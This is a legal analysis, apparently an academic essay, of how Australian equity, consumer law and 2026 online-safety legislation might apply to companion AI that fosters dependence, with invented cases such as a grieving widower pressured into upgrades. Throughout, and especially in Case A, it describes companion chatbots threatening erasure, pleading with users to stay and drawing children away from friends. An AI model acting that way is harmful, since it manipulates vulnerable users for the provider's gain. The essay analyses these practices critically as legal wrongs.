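A court can set aside a gift or contract for undue influence if the weaker party did not consent freely and independently. The claimant does not have to prove that the stronger party knew of any disability or behaved badly. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), an English case that Australian courts still cite, a woman joined a religious sisterhood, gave it about £7,000 and later left. The Court of Appeal thought the head of the sisterhood had acted honestly, and Lindley LJ found that the only pressure on the woman came from her training, her vows and the sisterhood's rules. The judges still agreed she could have recovered whatever remained of the money if she had sued promptly, but she lost because she waited about six years.

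To establish undue influence, a claimant can prove that someone actually overbore their will, or can rely on a presumption. The presumption arises automatically in a few relationships, such as solicitor and client. In others, the claimant must first prove that the other party had a position of trust or ascendancy over them. Once the presumption arises, the stronger party must show that the weaker one acted independently. In *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), the High Court of Australia set aside an illiterate 67-year-old widower's transfer of land to a relative of his late wife. He had come to depend on the relative, who could not show that his decision was free and informed. In *Thorne v Kennedy*, five of the seven judges relied on undue influence as well as unconscionable conduct.

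The relationship between a company and its customers is not one in which the law automatically presumes undue influence, so a user of companion AI would have to prove a relationship of influence. Chat logs would be good evidence if they showed that the user regularly asked the companion what to do about money and then did it. But Paterson and Bant (2026) point out in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that the doctrine developed around influence between people, and that an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined.

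Because software is not a legal person, the influence must belong to somebody else, most obviously the provider. If a company paid an employee to befriend lonely customers and sell to them, a court would readily treat the employee's influence as the company's. Scholz (2019), in *Algorithms and Contract Law*, argues that courts should treat algorithms as "constructive agents for the companies they serve", which would lead to the same result. The opposing view, that software is a tool, would too, since people who use a tool to influence somebody are responsible for that influence. The choice between agent and tool matters much less here than it does for deciding what a company knows.

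A provider has a better defence to a claim of undue influence if a third party wrote the character, because the recipient's knowledge usually matters when someone else holds the influence. In *Bank of New South Wales v Rogers* (1941), a woman mortgaged her property to cover the debts of an uncle who had long looked after her affairs. She could escape the mortgage because the bank had notice of their relationship. A provider might compare itself to the bank, and the creator of a popular character to the uncle. The comparison is weak if the provider trained the model, stores the memories and decides when the character mentions an upgrade.

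A 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs suggested that undue influence might limit the enforcement of consumer contracts made by algorithm. In 2020, Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead, writing in the Journal of Equity, examined whether the doctrine could adapt to contracts that algorithms help to form, rather than only perform. They were concerned that algorithms seem trustworthy, so people rely on them and stop deciding independently. That concern applies to a user who lets a companion choose their subscription, but not to one who distrusts the companion's advice and pays because they can't bear to lose the companion.

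In *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence*, Keren objects that courts conventionally reserve the doctrine for extremely vulnerable people and those close to them, which leaves out most victims of digital manipulation. Companion AI users are unusual because they often do describe a close relationship. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks considers whether AI companies could be fiduciaries, who must put another person's interests before their own. Marks thinks an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries failed because users did not trust them in the necessary way, but that companies now cultivate this trust by marketing AI as advisers, therapists and companions. Australian judges have not yet accepted this argument. If they did, a user could more easily establish the relationship of influence.

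The doctrine of undue influence still requires a transaction, and courts are slow to infer undue influence from a payment that ordinary motives explain, such as a $20 subscription. The doctrine is most useful to someone who made large purchases at the companion's urging. Such a user should sue soon after the influence ends, because the woman in *Allcard* lost a good claim by waiting.

### The unfair trading law

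The Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Act 2026 dates from 2 July 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2027, according to *Fair enough*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) traces the reform to concerns about harmful practices, particularly in digital and subscription-based markets. LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, says the Act should cover conduct that may not clearly be misleading or unconscionable, or involve an unfair contract term.

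The new general prohibition applies when a business manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, if the conduct causes or is likely to cause detriment. Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament* adds that the detriment may be "financial or otherwise". The conduct must be connected with supplying or offering to supply goods or services, but the consumer need not have bought anything.

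None of these summaries mentions a special disability or knowledge, and Sparke Helmore says that the Act covers conduct that is merely "likely to manipulate". That phrase seems to describe an effect, because a message can be likely to manipulate people whether or not its sender planned that, although a provider might argue that manipulation is deliberate by nature. If it does describe an effect, a provider whose model had learned to plead for money without anyone noticing could breach the Act, even though the provider would probably defeat an *Amadio* claim.

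### Whether manipulation includes cultivating attachment

Companion AI usually influences its users for months before any large purchase, and it is unclear how much of that time the Act covers. Sparke Helmore's guide applies both "manipulates" and "distorts" to consumer decision-making. LSJ and Bright Law describe manipulation of the consumer, and LSJ mentions a decision only for distortion. Under Sparke Helmore's version, a user would have to identify a decision that the provider affected, but under the other version, the user could complain about the attachment itself.

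In most disputes the two readings would give the same answer. Suppose a companion AI has grown steadily more affectionate for eight months. On the night its user comes home from a funeral, it says it is afraid of forgetting them and offers a larger memory, which the user buys. The purchase is a decision, and a court could treat the previous eight months as part of how the provider influenced it, because conduct can be connected with a supply without happening at the time of purchase. Renewing a plan or abandoning an attempt to cancel is also a decision.

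The readings lead to different results for a user who pays the same small fee every month, never tries to leave, and gradually stops sleeping properly and seeing friends. Those losses could count as non-financial detriment. It is harder to say that the provider manipulated the user if the companion was only kind, attentive and always available, since, as in *Xu v Lin*, the user was paying for that. A claim would be stronger if the companion had criticised the user's friends or complained whenever the user went out, because those tactics work against the user's choices and go beyond good company.

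The Act will therefore probably cover attachment that a provider uses to influence a decision, but is much less likely to cover attachment that simply results from an engaging product. The distortion part doesn't help much with attachment that develops slowly, because the user's feelings have changed rather than the setting in which they decide. It fits better when the provider hides the cancellation button or falsely warns that the companion will lose its memory at midnight.

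The Act also contains rules on subscriptions. DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws* (2026) reports that businesses must give clearer disclosures and make cancellation easier. Those rules should help users who are only mildly attached, and nobody will have to prove dependence. However, a provider could offer one-tap cancellation and still have the companion plead with the user to stay. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on farewells suggest that such pleas might delay some people even when leaving is easy. The general prohibition, not the cancellation rules, would determine whether the pleas are lawful.

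### The Digital Duty of Care

The Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, comes closer to addressing psychological injury than equity or the unfair trading law, neither of which was designed mainly for that purpose. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the Bill's central requirement, that online services "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment". Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among those covered, along with social media, games and apps. Providers must deal with risks from their features and tools as well as from content.

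Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports that the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate because the opposition Coalition opposed the bill. In return, the Greens obtained a late addition that lets individuals and groups sue over a breach. A separate complaints body will offer a quicker route than suing.

Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) details that right, based on another outlet, CryptoSlate's, reading of the bill. A claimant must prove that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to the harm. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, one harmful interaction does not by itself prove a breach. A court can award damages, including for emotional distress, and can grant an injunction or order an apology. The deadline for suing is six years after the harm or the claimant's 21st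 birthday, whichever is later.

That would help someone like Hayley, the Replika user, if her distress had become an illness. Unlike *Amadio*, this statute does not require the provider to have gained anything. It is less certain how serious the harm must be. *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) refers to "recognised psychological harm", which suggests a diagnosable condition, while Called It's account of damages for emotional distress sounds broader.

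Causation will still be difficult to prove, because an average effect like the one Kirk and colleagues measured does not show what caused one person's illness. Under the words "substantially contributed", a claimant may not have to prove that the chatbot was the only or main cause, but would still have to connect it to their own illness. Message logs and medical notes from the time would therefore matter as much as they do in equity.

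*Kakavas* largely protects a provider that never thinks about dependence. The duty under the new law should change this, because the provider must try to identify foreseeable risks in advance. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that providers must write a risk assessment every year, and Stan adds that these assessments must cover addictive design such as endless scroll. If an assessment also discusses dependence on a companion, a claimant could use it in a case under section 21. It would help less in an *Amadio* claim, which concerns one user.

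The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The percentage is larger only for companies with annual revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so it is aimed at firms such as Meta and Google. For most specialist companion providers, the maximum would be the fixed sum, which would be enough to close many of them.

The duty and the right to sue both start twelve months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act, so neither can apply before late November 2027. Someone who became ill because of a chatbot in 2026 therefore can't rely on the duty.

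### The amendment on children's dependence

The legislation deals with emotional dependence directly, but only for children. The government accepted an amendment on chatbots from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, before the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October. The amendment covers chatbot output or behaviour that simulates emotional intimacy, but only where this also "encourages or fosters a child's dependence" on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes this wording from the *Guardian*.

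A chatbot that tells a teenager it is proud of them may simulate intimacy, but it falls outside the House's definition unless it also fosters dependence that replaces human relationships. That definition is narrower than the description in Stan's report on the final vote, which says the law will bar chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and does not stop children from using chatbots.

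A regulator may find the last part of the definition hard to prove, because a 14-year-old who talks to a companion every night may also play football and have friends. The best evidence would be the chatbot's own messages, for example if it told the child that their friends didn't understand them. Because "encourages" is an alternative to "fosters", a regulator could argue that such messages are enough even if the child kept their friends.

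The amendment concerns what a chatbot does, not how its provider markets it. This is sensible because eSafety's survey found that far more children had used a general assistant for something personal than had ever used a companion. To comply without changing its product for adults, a provider would have to know which users were children. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined age checks and their harm to privacy, among other matters. A provider that couldn't identify children, or preferred not to check ages, would have to make the companion less intimate for everyone.

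### The censorship objection and the gap for adults

The Coalition opposed the bill mainly because of its effect on speech. Its communications spokesperson, Senator Sarah Henderson, said the bill rested on "undefined concepts of harm" and undermined freedom of expression, according to Information Age. The Liberal Party of Australia had warned in an earlier statement, *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, that the draft gave politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech", including news and political debate, and left too much to the minister.

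The objection is somewhat persuasive for social media, where a company facing a large fine may remove a lawful post that somebody might call harmful. It is weaker for a companion AI that threatens to disappear unless the user pays, because restricting that message would not stop anyone from expressing a political opinion. But a vague law could still do harm here, because a provider unsure what it prohibits might program its companion to end every conversation about grief or self-harm, and some adults would lose the only place where they talk about those things.

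Parliament defined harmful dependence only for children, although a precise definition for adults could have answered the objection. An adult must therefore rely on the general duty, which concerns "seriously harmful" material and conduct and the risks of a service's features. According to UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary on the September draft, the meaning of a safe online environment was narrow because the draft framed it as protection from harmful content and conduct, and conservative parties' free-speech campaign made anything wider very unlikely.

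A provider could also argue from the Chaney amendment that Parliament considered emotional dependence on chatbots and chose to mention only children, so it must have meant to leave adults free to choose what they depend on. A claimant could answer that a specific rule for children does not narrow the general duty that protects everyone. That answer seems right where an adult has become seriously ill and a particular feature contributed, but it is less convincing where the adult complains only of being dependent.

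A 60-year-old widower, for example, might talk to a companion for six hours a day, no longer answer his daughter's calls and pay $20 a month, which he can afford. He isn't ill, and the companion never sent him a seriously harmful message or urged him to buy anything. He probably has no claim under any of these laws, even if the provider designed the companion to keep him talking. Many people would think the law should leave him alone. Others would want the provider to act before he became ill, and the closest the new law comes to requiring that is the annual risk assessment.

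### Europe, China and California

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if it materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a provider can breach it without intending to. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

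This is the foreign rule closest to special disability, but it covers fewer categories of vulnerability. A user with severe depression might qualify through disability. Someone who is only lonely would have to argue that loneliness is a social situation, although the Act's preamble gives examples such as extreme poverty and belonging to a minority. Infatuation like Diprose's does not obviously fit any category. Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre, a think tank, argues that existing EU rules are insufficient for AI companions and makes three proposals for a planned Digital Fairness Act.

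China has gone further than the EU or Australia in treating dependence itself as the problem. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the government introduced rules in 2026 to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots. The article's headline links the crackdown to China's falling number of births, which equity does not aim to address.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, mostly requires providers to inform users and prepare for emergencies. A provider must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum makes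 small claims more practical than they are under *Amadio*. But the law does not prohibit providers from fostering an adult's dependence.

### *Garcia v Character Technologies*

American claimants have also used product liability, which makes a company responsible for injuries from a defective product. Megan Garcia, the Florida mother whose case settled, sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to UTS (2026), she alleged that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys. She claimed the app's design was dangerous and the company had failed to warn of the danger.

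In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. She accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as free speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that its output was speech. The distinction between design and ideas could also help an Australian court answer the censorship objection, because a court can require an age check or a working exit without deciding what a companion may say.

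The parties reported their settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Conway's ruling only allowed the case to continue and does not bind other courts. Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, notes that similar wrongful-death suits are pending in several states. Damages may also be hard to collect if a provider is insolvent, and its creditors may want to sell its users' private conversations. In November 2026, according to Called It, 42 state attorneys general were trying to stop an auction of Character.AI chats in a bankruptcy court.

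Someone could bring a claim like Garcia's in Australia without new legislation. The ACL makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by safety defects in their goods, and its definition of goods includes computer software. A provider would probably reply that a chatbot running on the provider's own servers is a service, and that the app only gives users access to it.

### The routes compared

| Route | Does it need a transaction? | Does it need a disability? | Does it need knowledge? | Whom it protects |
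|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscionable dealing | Yes | Yes, a special disability | Yes, about this claimant | A person who could not judge their own interests |
| Undue influence | Yes | No, but another party must hold influence over them | No, unless a third party holds the influence | A person who did not consent freely |
| Section 21 | No, but the conduct must relate to supply | Probably not | Not always, but it helps greatly | Customers, individually or as a group |
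| Unfair trading law, from July 2027 | No, an offer is enough | No | Apparently not | Consumers |
| Digital Duty of Care, general duty, from late 2027 at the earliest | No | No | No, if the risk was foreseeable | All users, against serious harm |
| Digital Duty of Care, chatbot amendment, from the same date | No | No, but the chatbot must encourage or foster dependence | No, if the risk was foreseeable | Children |
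| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Yes, from age, disability or social or economic situation | No, a harmful effect is enough | People in those groups |
| California's companion law | No | No | Only for the extra rules on minors | Users, especially minors |
| US product liability | No | No | Not for strict liability | People whom a defective product injures |

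## Remedies and three worked cases

The remedies available to a user depend on which body of law the claim succeeds under. In equity, a court can undo a dealing and order the return of what the user handed over. Under the ACL, a court can also order the provider to compensate the user for other losses, change how it operates and pay a penalty.

### Undoing a dealing in equity

Rescission is fairly simple when the weaker party gave away a house, because the recipient can transfer it back. A user who wants six months of fees returned cannot give back the conversations, but courts of equity have long dealt with this sort of problem. In the High Court of Australia's *Alati v Kruger* (1955), a man bought a business from a seller who had lied about it, and the business deteriorated and eventually closed. The court still let him rescind, because courts of equity can adjust the accounts between parties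 who can't return exactly what they received. A provider therefore could not defeat a claim by pointing out that the user had already used the service, though it could ask to keep some of the fees for supplying it.

The High Court of Australia's *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998) shows how complicated such an adjustment can become. The majority let Bill York's nephew Neil keep the land and set aside only part of the deed that had forgiven most of the price. They sent the case back to a Queensland judge to calculate how much, because the estate had to allow for York's genuine wish to benefit Neil. Gleeson CJ and Callinan J objected that cancelling the deed but not the sale would make Neil pay a price he had never agreed to and leave York's daughters better off than if the deal had never happened. The majority's allowance for Neil partly answers this objection, but it required another hearing, which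 would make no sense in a dispute over an app.

*Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete (SA) Pty Ltd* offers an easier model. A company director guaranteed his company's debts so that a supplier would keep delivering concrete. The supplier had led him to think he was promising to pay only for future deliveries, but the document also covered more than $200,000 that the company already owed. The High Court released him from the existing debt but held him to the guarantee for future deliveries, which he would have given anyway. A court could likewise ask what a user of companion AI would have paid without the exploitation. Someone who would have kept a A$20 plan anyway should pay for that plan and recover the rest.

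Rescission does nothing about lost sleep or lost friends, and it doesn't punish the provider. Bigwood and colleagues call the remedies under the consumer statutes "much weightier".

### What the ACL adds

The ACL (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) gives a court many more options. A customer who loses money because of a breach of section 21 has six years to sue for damages. The court can declare a contract void from a date it chooses, change its terms or order a refund. It can also order the company to supply specified services at its own expense, which might suit a user who wants a refund but also wants to keep the companion. An injunction can stop a particular practice, or forbid a company to supply a service except on the court's terms. If the ACCC asks, the court can order the company, for up to three years, to train its staff and revise the internal operations that led to the breach.

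According to the ACCC, the fixed part of the maximum penalty for companies has risen to A$100 million for conduct on or after 28 March 2026. The law firm Ashurst explains that the maximum is the largest of three amounts: that fixed sum, three times the benefit the company gained, or, if the court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. The maximum for individuals is still A$2.5 million. JWS (2026), another law firm, notes that the increase is not retrospective, so the old fixed sum of A$50 million still applies to earlier conduct.

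The maximum penalty for most companion AI providers is A$100 million, because the second amount exceeds the first only if a provider gains more than about A$33 million from a breach. A court would normally order much less against a small company, since it must consider the losses, the circumstances and any earlier breaches. When Valve was penalised A$3 million, the maximum was A$1.1 million for each breach. Penalties go to the government, not users, but if a company cannot afford both a penalty and compensation, the court must put compensation first.

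### Why few users would sue

Someone who pays A$30 a month for two years spends A$720. To recover it under *Amadio*, they would need a psychologist's report, the provider's internal records and probably a lawyer to argue about *Kakavas*. Any one of these could cost more than A$720. The loser in an Australian court also usually pays much of the winner's costs. A consumer tribunal is cheaper, but the user would need much the same evidence there and might then have to enforce the order against a company overseas.

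Embarrassment is another obstacle. *APS discusses AI chatbot companions with ABC*, a news article republished by the Australian Psychological Society, quotes Raffaele Ciriello, who studies companion AI at the University of Sydney, on the "stigma and shame" around it. He says many users keep their companions secret. To sue, they would have to give their most private conversations to the provider's lawyers, who might read them aloud in court.

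A class action would spread the cost of suing. Seven or more people can bring one in the Federal Court if their claims arise from similar circumstances and share a substantial common issue. Users of the same companion app would share several issues, such as what the companion told people who tried to leave, who approved those messages and what the provider's tests had shown. But special disability depends on the individual, so even if the court found that the provider had designed a message to exploit dependent users, it would still have to decide whether each member could judge their own interests on the day they paid, and whether the provider knew enough about that member.

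Deciding those individual questions could cost the class everything it stood to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 users lost A$300 each. Their claims are worth A$3 million together, but assessing each person's state of mind at A$1,000 a person would cost A$10 million. A claim under section 21 avoids most of that expense, because the members probably don't have to prove a special disability.

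Class members would still have to prove that the breach caused their losses, and the provider's tests could help them do so. If the tests showed that two thirds of the users who stayed after the companion pleaded with them would otherwise have left, a court could estimate the whole class's loss. The Federal Court can award a class a single sum if it can assess the total with reasonable accuracy.

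A more practical option is for the ACCC to ask the court to order a refund for people who are not part of the case, which it can do if a breach has caused losses to a group of customers. The court does not have to decide exactly who those people are or what kind of loss each suffered. The order cannot include damages, so it could refund what users paid the company but not compensate them for an illness. A user who accepts the refund gives up any other claim for the same loss, which is a good bargain when the loss is A$300. But users can't make the ACCC take the case, and the agency has many other industries to monitor.

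### Remedies that hurt the user

Cancelling a contract or banning a feature may take away something the user badly wants to keep. In 2023, Replika turned off its erotic features after warnings from Italian regulators, an event that became known as "the lobotomy". Ciriello, who documented the aftermath, had never seen such an emotional response from users and compared it to losing a human partner, according to the article republished by the Australian Psychological Society. There was also talk of users contemplating suicide. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users of another companion app, Soulmate, described its shutdown as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

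These accounts do not show how common such distress was, since users who hardly minded had less reason to talk about it. They also do not establish that the distressed users were under a special disability, because people with sound judgment grieve too. But they give a court good reason to be careful about how it helps someone in this position.

A court could order a refund and leave the account open. It could ban false deadlines or pleas without changing the companion's memory or personality. If a feature had to be removed, the court could give the provider time to warn users and let them save their conversations. A user who feared losing the companion during the case could ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. The user might have to promise to cover the provider's losses if the claim failed, but the ACL does not let a court demand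 that promise from the ACCC.

Leaving the account open might also prolong the dependence that led to the claim. A judge is poorly placed to decide whether an adult should keep using a companion, and probably should not try. These precautions would help little if refunds and penalties bankrupted the provider, because all its users might then lose their companions, including those who had never complained.

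### Case A: the threat of erasure

The people in this case and the next two are invented. The 2026 laws are applied as if the same events had happened after those laws came into force.

Colin's wife has recently died. He subscribes to an AI companion and pays A$20 a month for six months. The companion then tells him that the company will erase it unless he upgrades, and he spends A$3,400 in five weeks. Staff had seen a flag on his account marking him as distressed before he made the first of these larger payments.

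| Question | The A$120 | The A$3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | A subscription with monthly charges | Several upgrades, each a separate purchase |
| Disability | Possible because of his grief, but such small payments don't suggest it | Likely, given his grief, the threat and the sudden spending |
| Knowledge | None when he signed up | Arguable, because staff had seen the flag |
| Exploitation | None. He paid the usual price for a service he received | Strong. The threat played on his fear of another loss |
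| Remedy | None | A refund, perhaps less a small sum for ordinary use |

Colin would not recover the A$120. Grief may have affected his judgment from the start, but the provider had no reason to think so and put no pressure on him. Bereaved people can also choose a companion sensibly. Alaina Winters, a retired American professor quoted in the same ABC article, joined Replika 13 months after her wife died and paid US$300 for a lifetime membership. She had considered the risk of becoming isolated and decided it was worth taking. She says her AI husband has connected her with more people.

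The A$3,400 is different because Colin had been paying less than A$5 a week and was now paying A$680, an increase that ordinary motives do not easily explain. He also believed, as Diprose did, that only his money could prevent a disaster. He could succeed even if the company really would have erased the companion, because Kennedy's threat in *Thorne* was also true. If the threat was false, Colin has an easier claim, since the ACL separately prohibits misleading conduct and he would not have to prove a disability.

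Knowledge is the weakest part of Colin's case. Many distressed people can judge whether to buy an upgrade, so the flag alone doesn't prove that staff knew Colin could not. If they had opened his messages and read him begging for time to find the money, they would have known enough. If they saw only the flag, he would have to prove wilful blindness. Kucharski's *'Special disadvantage'* describes the agent in *Stubbings* as deliberately turning a blind eye, and staff who saw the flag and let the threats continue would be in a similar position.

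The provider might reply that the model wrote the threat and the staff did nothing. The majority in *Bridgewater* held that passively accepting a benefit can be enough for relief, but *Kakavas* makes it riskier for Colin to rely on this if the staff were only careless. Colin would probably recover the A$3,400 in equity. The court might deduct about A$23, the price of five more weeks on his old plan, if he would have kept that plan anyway. He would probably lose if nobody at the provider had seen the flag until after his last payment.

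That change would do less damage to a claim under section 21. Colin could argue that the threat was an unfair tactic, and the ACCC could challenge the provider's whole practice of threatening erasure to sell upgrades. Colin would probably recover the A$3,400 under this section too, but not the A$120.

The unfair trading law would give Colin the most direct claim. The bill's official explanation, quoted by DLA Piper, describes manipulation as wrongful interference that changes what consumers do, against their interests. High-pressure tactics that create false urgency are one example. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the manipulation be unreasonable. A provider could still send an honest notice that it was about to delete old data, just as a shop can display how much stock it has left. But it could not safely use even a true notice to frighten a grieving man into spending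 thousands of dollars. The provider would keep the A$120 under this law too. The Digital Duty of Care would add little unless Colin became seriously ill.

### Case B: the contented subscriber

Denise is lonely and pays A$30 a month for two years, or A$720 in total. Her companion never pressures her, and she can cancel in a few taps.

Denise's subscription is a transaction, but she would struggle to meet the rest of the test. Loneliness was not enough to establish a special disability for Johnson, and a modest monthly fee is poor evidence of impaired judgment. The provider knows nothing in particular about her, has charged her the usual price and has done nothing to stop her leaving. A court would therefore have no reason to grant her an equitable remedy.

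Denise would probably lose under section 21 for the same reasons. The unfair trading law would not help either, because the provider has not manipulated her or made it harder for her to decide. DLA Piper reports that subscription suppliers will have to make cancellation easy to find, limit it to the steps reasonably necessary, and let anyone who joined online cancel online. Denise's provider seems to do all this already, though it would also have to explain the charges and renewals clearly before she signed up. She has suffered no serious harm that would trigger the Digital Duty of Care.

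Denise may still have lost interest in other people. Nan Gao, a visiting fellow at the University of New South Wales, led an exploratory study of more than 200 people and found that 95% were satisfied with their AI companions, but 63% said they had become less interested in real-life relationships. The study can't show that the companions caused this, but people can evidently like a service while their interest in other people declines. None of these laws would make a provider refund Denise for that loss alone.

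Exploitation is the weakest part of her case. Even if she proved that she was under a special disability and that the provider knew it, the provider could answer that it had treated her fairly. The result could be reversed if she told the support team after 18 months that she was going without medicine to pay for the app and could not make herself stop, and the staff responded by having her companion beg her to stay. Her message would be evidence of a disability and would give the staff actual knowledge of it. Their response would be exploitation, and would also support claims under section 21 and the unfair trading law. She could then recover the last six payments, worth A$180, but not the A$540 she had paid before her message. Hardly anyone would go to court for A$180, so in practice she would need the provider to offer a refund or the ACCC to seek one.

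### Case C: the teenager who pays nothing

Tess is 15 and uses a free companion. Over several months she stops seeing her friends.

Tess's age would make a special disability easier to prove than it is for Denise. She might also prove knowledge if the provider knew how old she was and staff had read how much she relied on the companion. Exploitation would depend on whether the provider had used her dependence to gain something from her, such as permission to use her messages. The transaction is the weakest part of her claim because she has paid nothing.

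A court could set aside any permission the child gave for the provider to train models on her conversations. She may not need *Amadio* for that, since a child can often get out of a contract that does not benefit her. She paid nothing, so there is no money to return, and a court can't restore her friendships. If staff knew her age, had read that she had nobody else to talk to, and used that knowledge to sell her an A$900 upgrade, she would have a strong claim for the A$900 but still no claim for the lost friendships.

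Section 21 can apply without a payment, but Tess's withdrawal does not by itself prove that the provider acted unconscionably. The ACCC would need evidence about the system, such as a pattern of messages that discouraged children from going out and test results from which managers learned of the effect. Without that evidence, a case under section 21 would probably fail.

The unfair trading law is a closer call. DLA Piper notes that detriment can include wasted time and other negative impacts, so Tess would not need to have lost money. Somebody would still have to prove that the companion manipulated her or distorted her choices. She would probably lose if the companion was only pleasant company.

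The Digital Duty of Care suits Tess's case best, because its amendment covers children's dependence. If her messages show the companion using affection to draw her away from her friends, and the provider took no appropriate action to prevent it, the regulator would probably have a good case. Tess would find it harder to win damages, because losing touch with friends may not be serious enough unless she also became ill.

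The provider would probably argue that Tess lost her friends before she turned to the companion. Nguyen and colleagues note Megan Garcia's allegation that her son withdrew from offline activities. Her lawsuit could have tested a similar question, but it settled first. The dates on Tess's messages would help show which came first. If she was already writing about a falling-out at school in her first week, and the companion kept suggesting that she call her friends, the regulator's case would be weak. If she was turning down invitations by the third month because the companion said it would miss her, the case would be much stronger.
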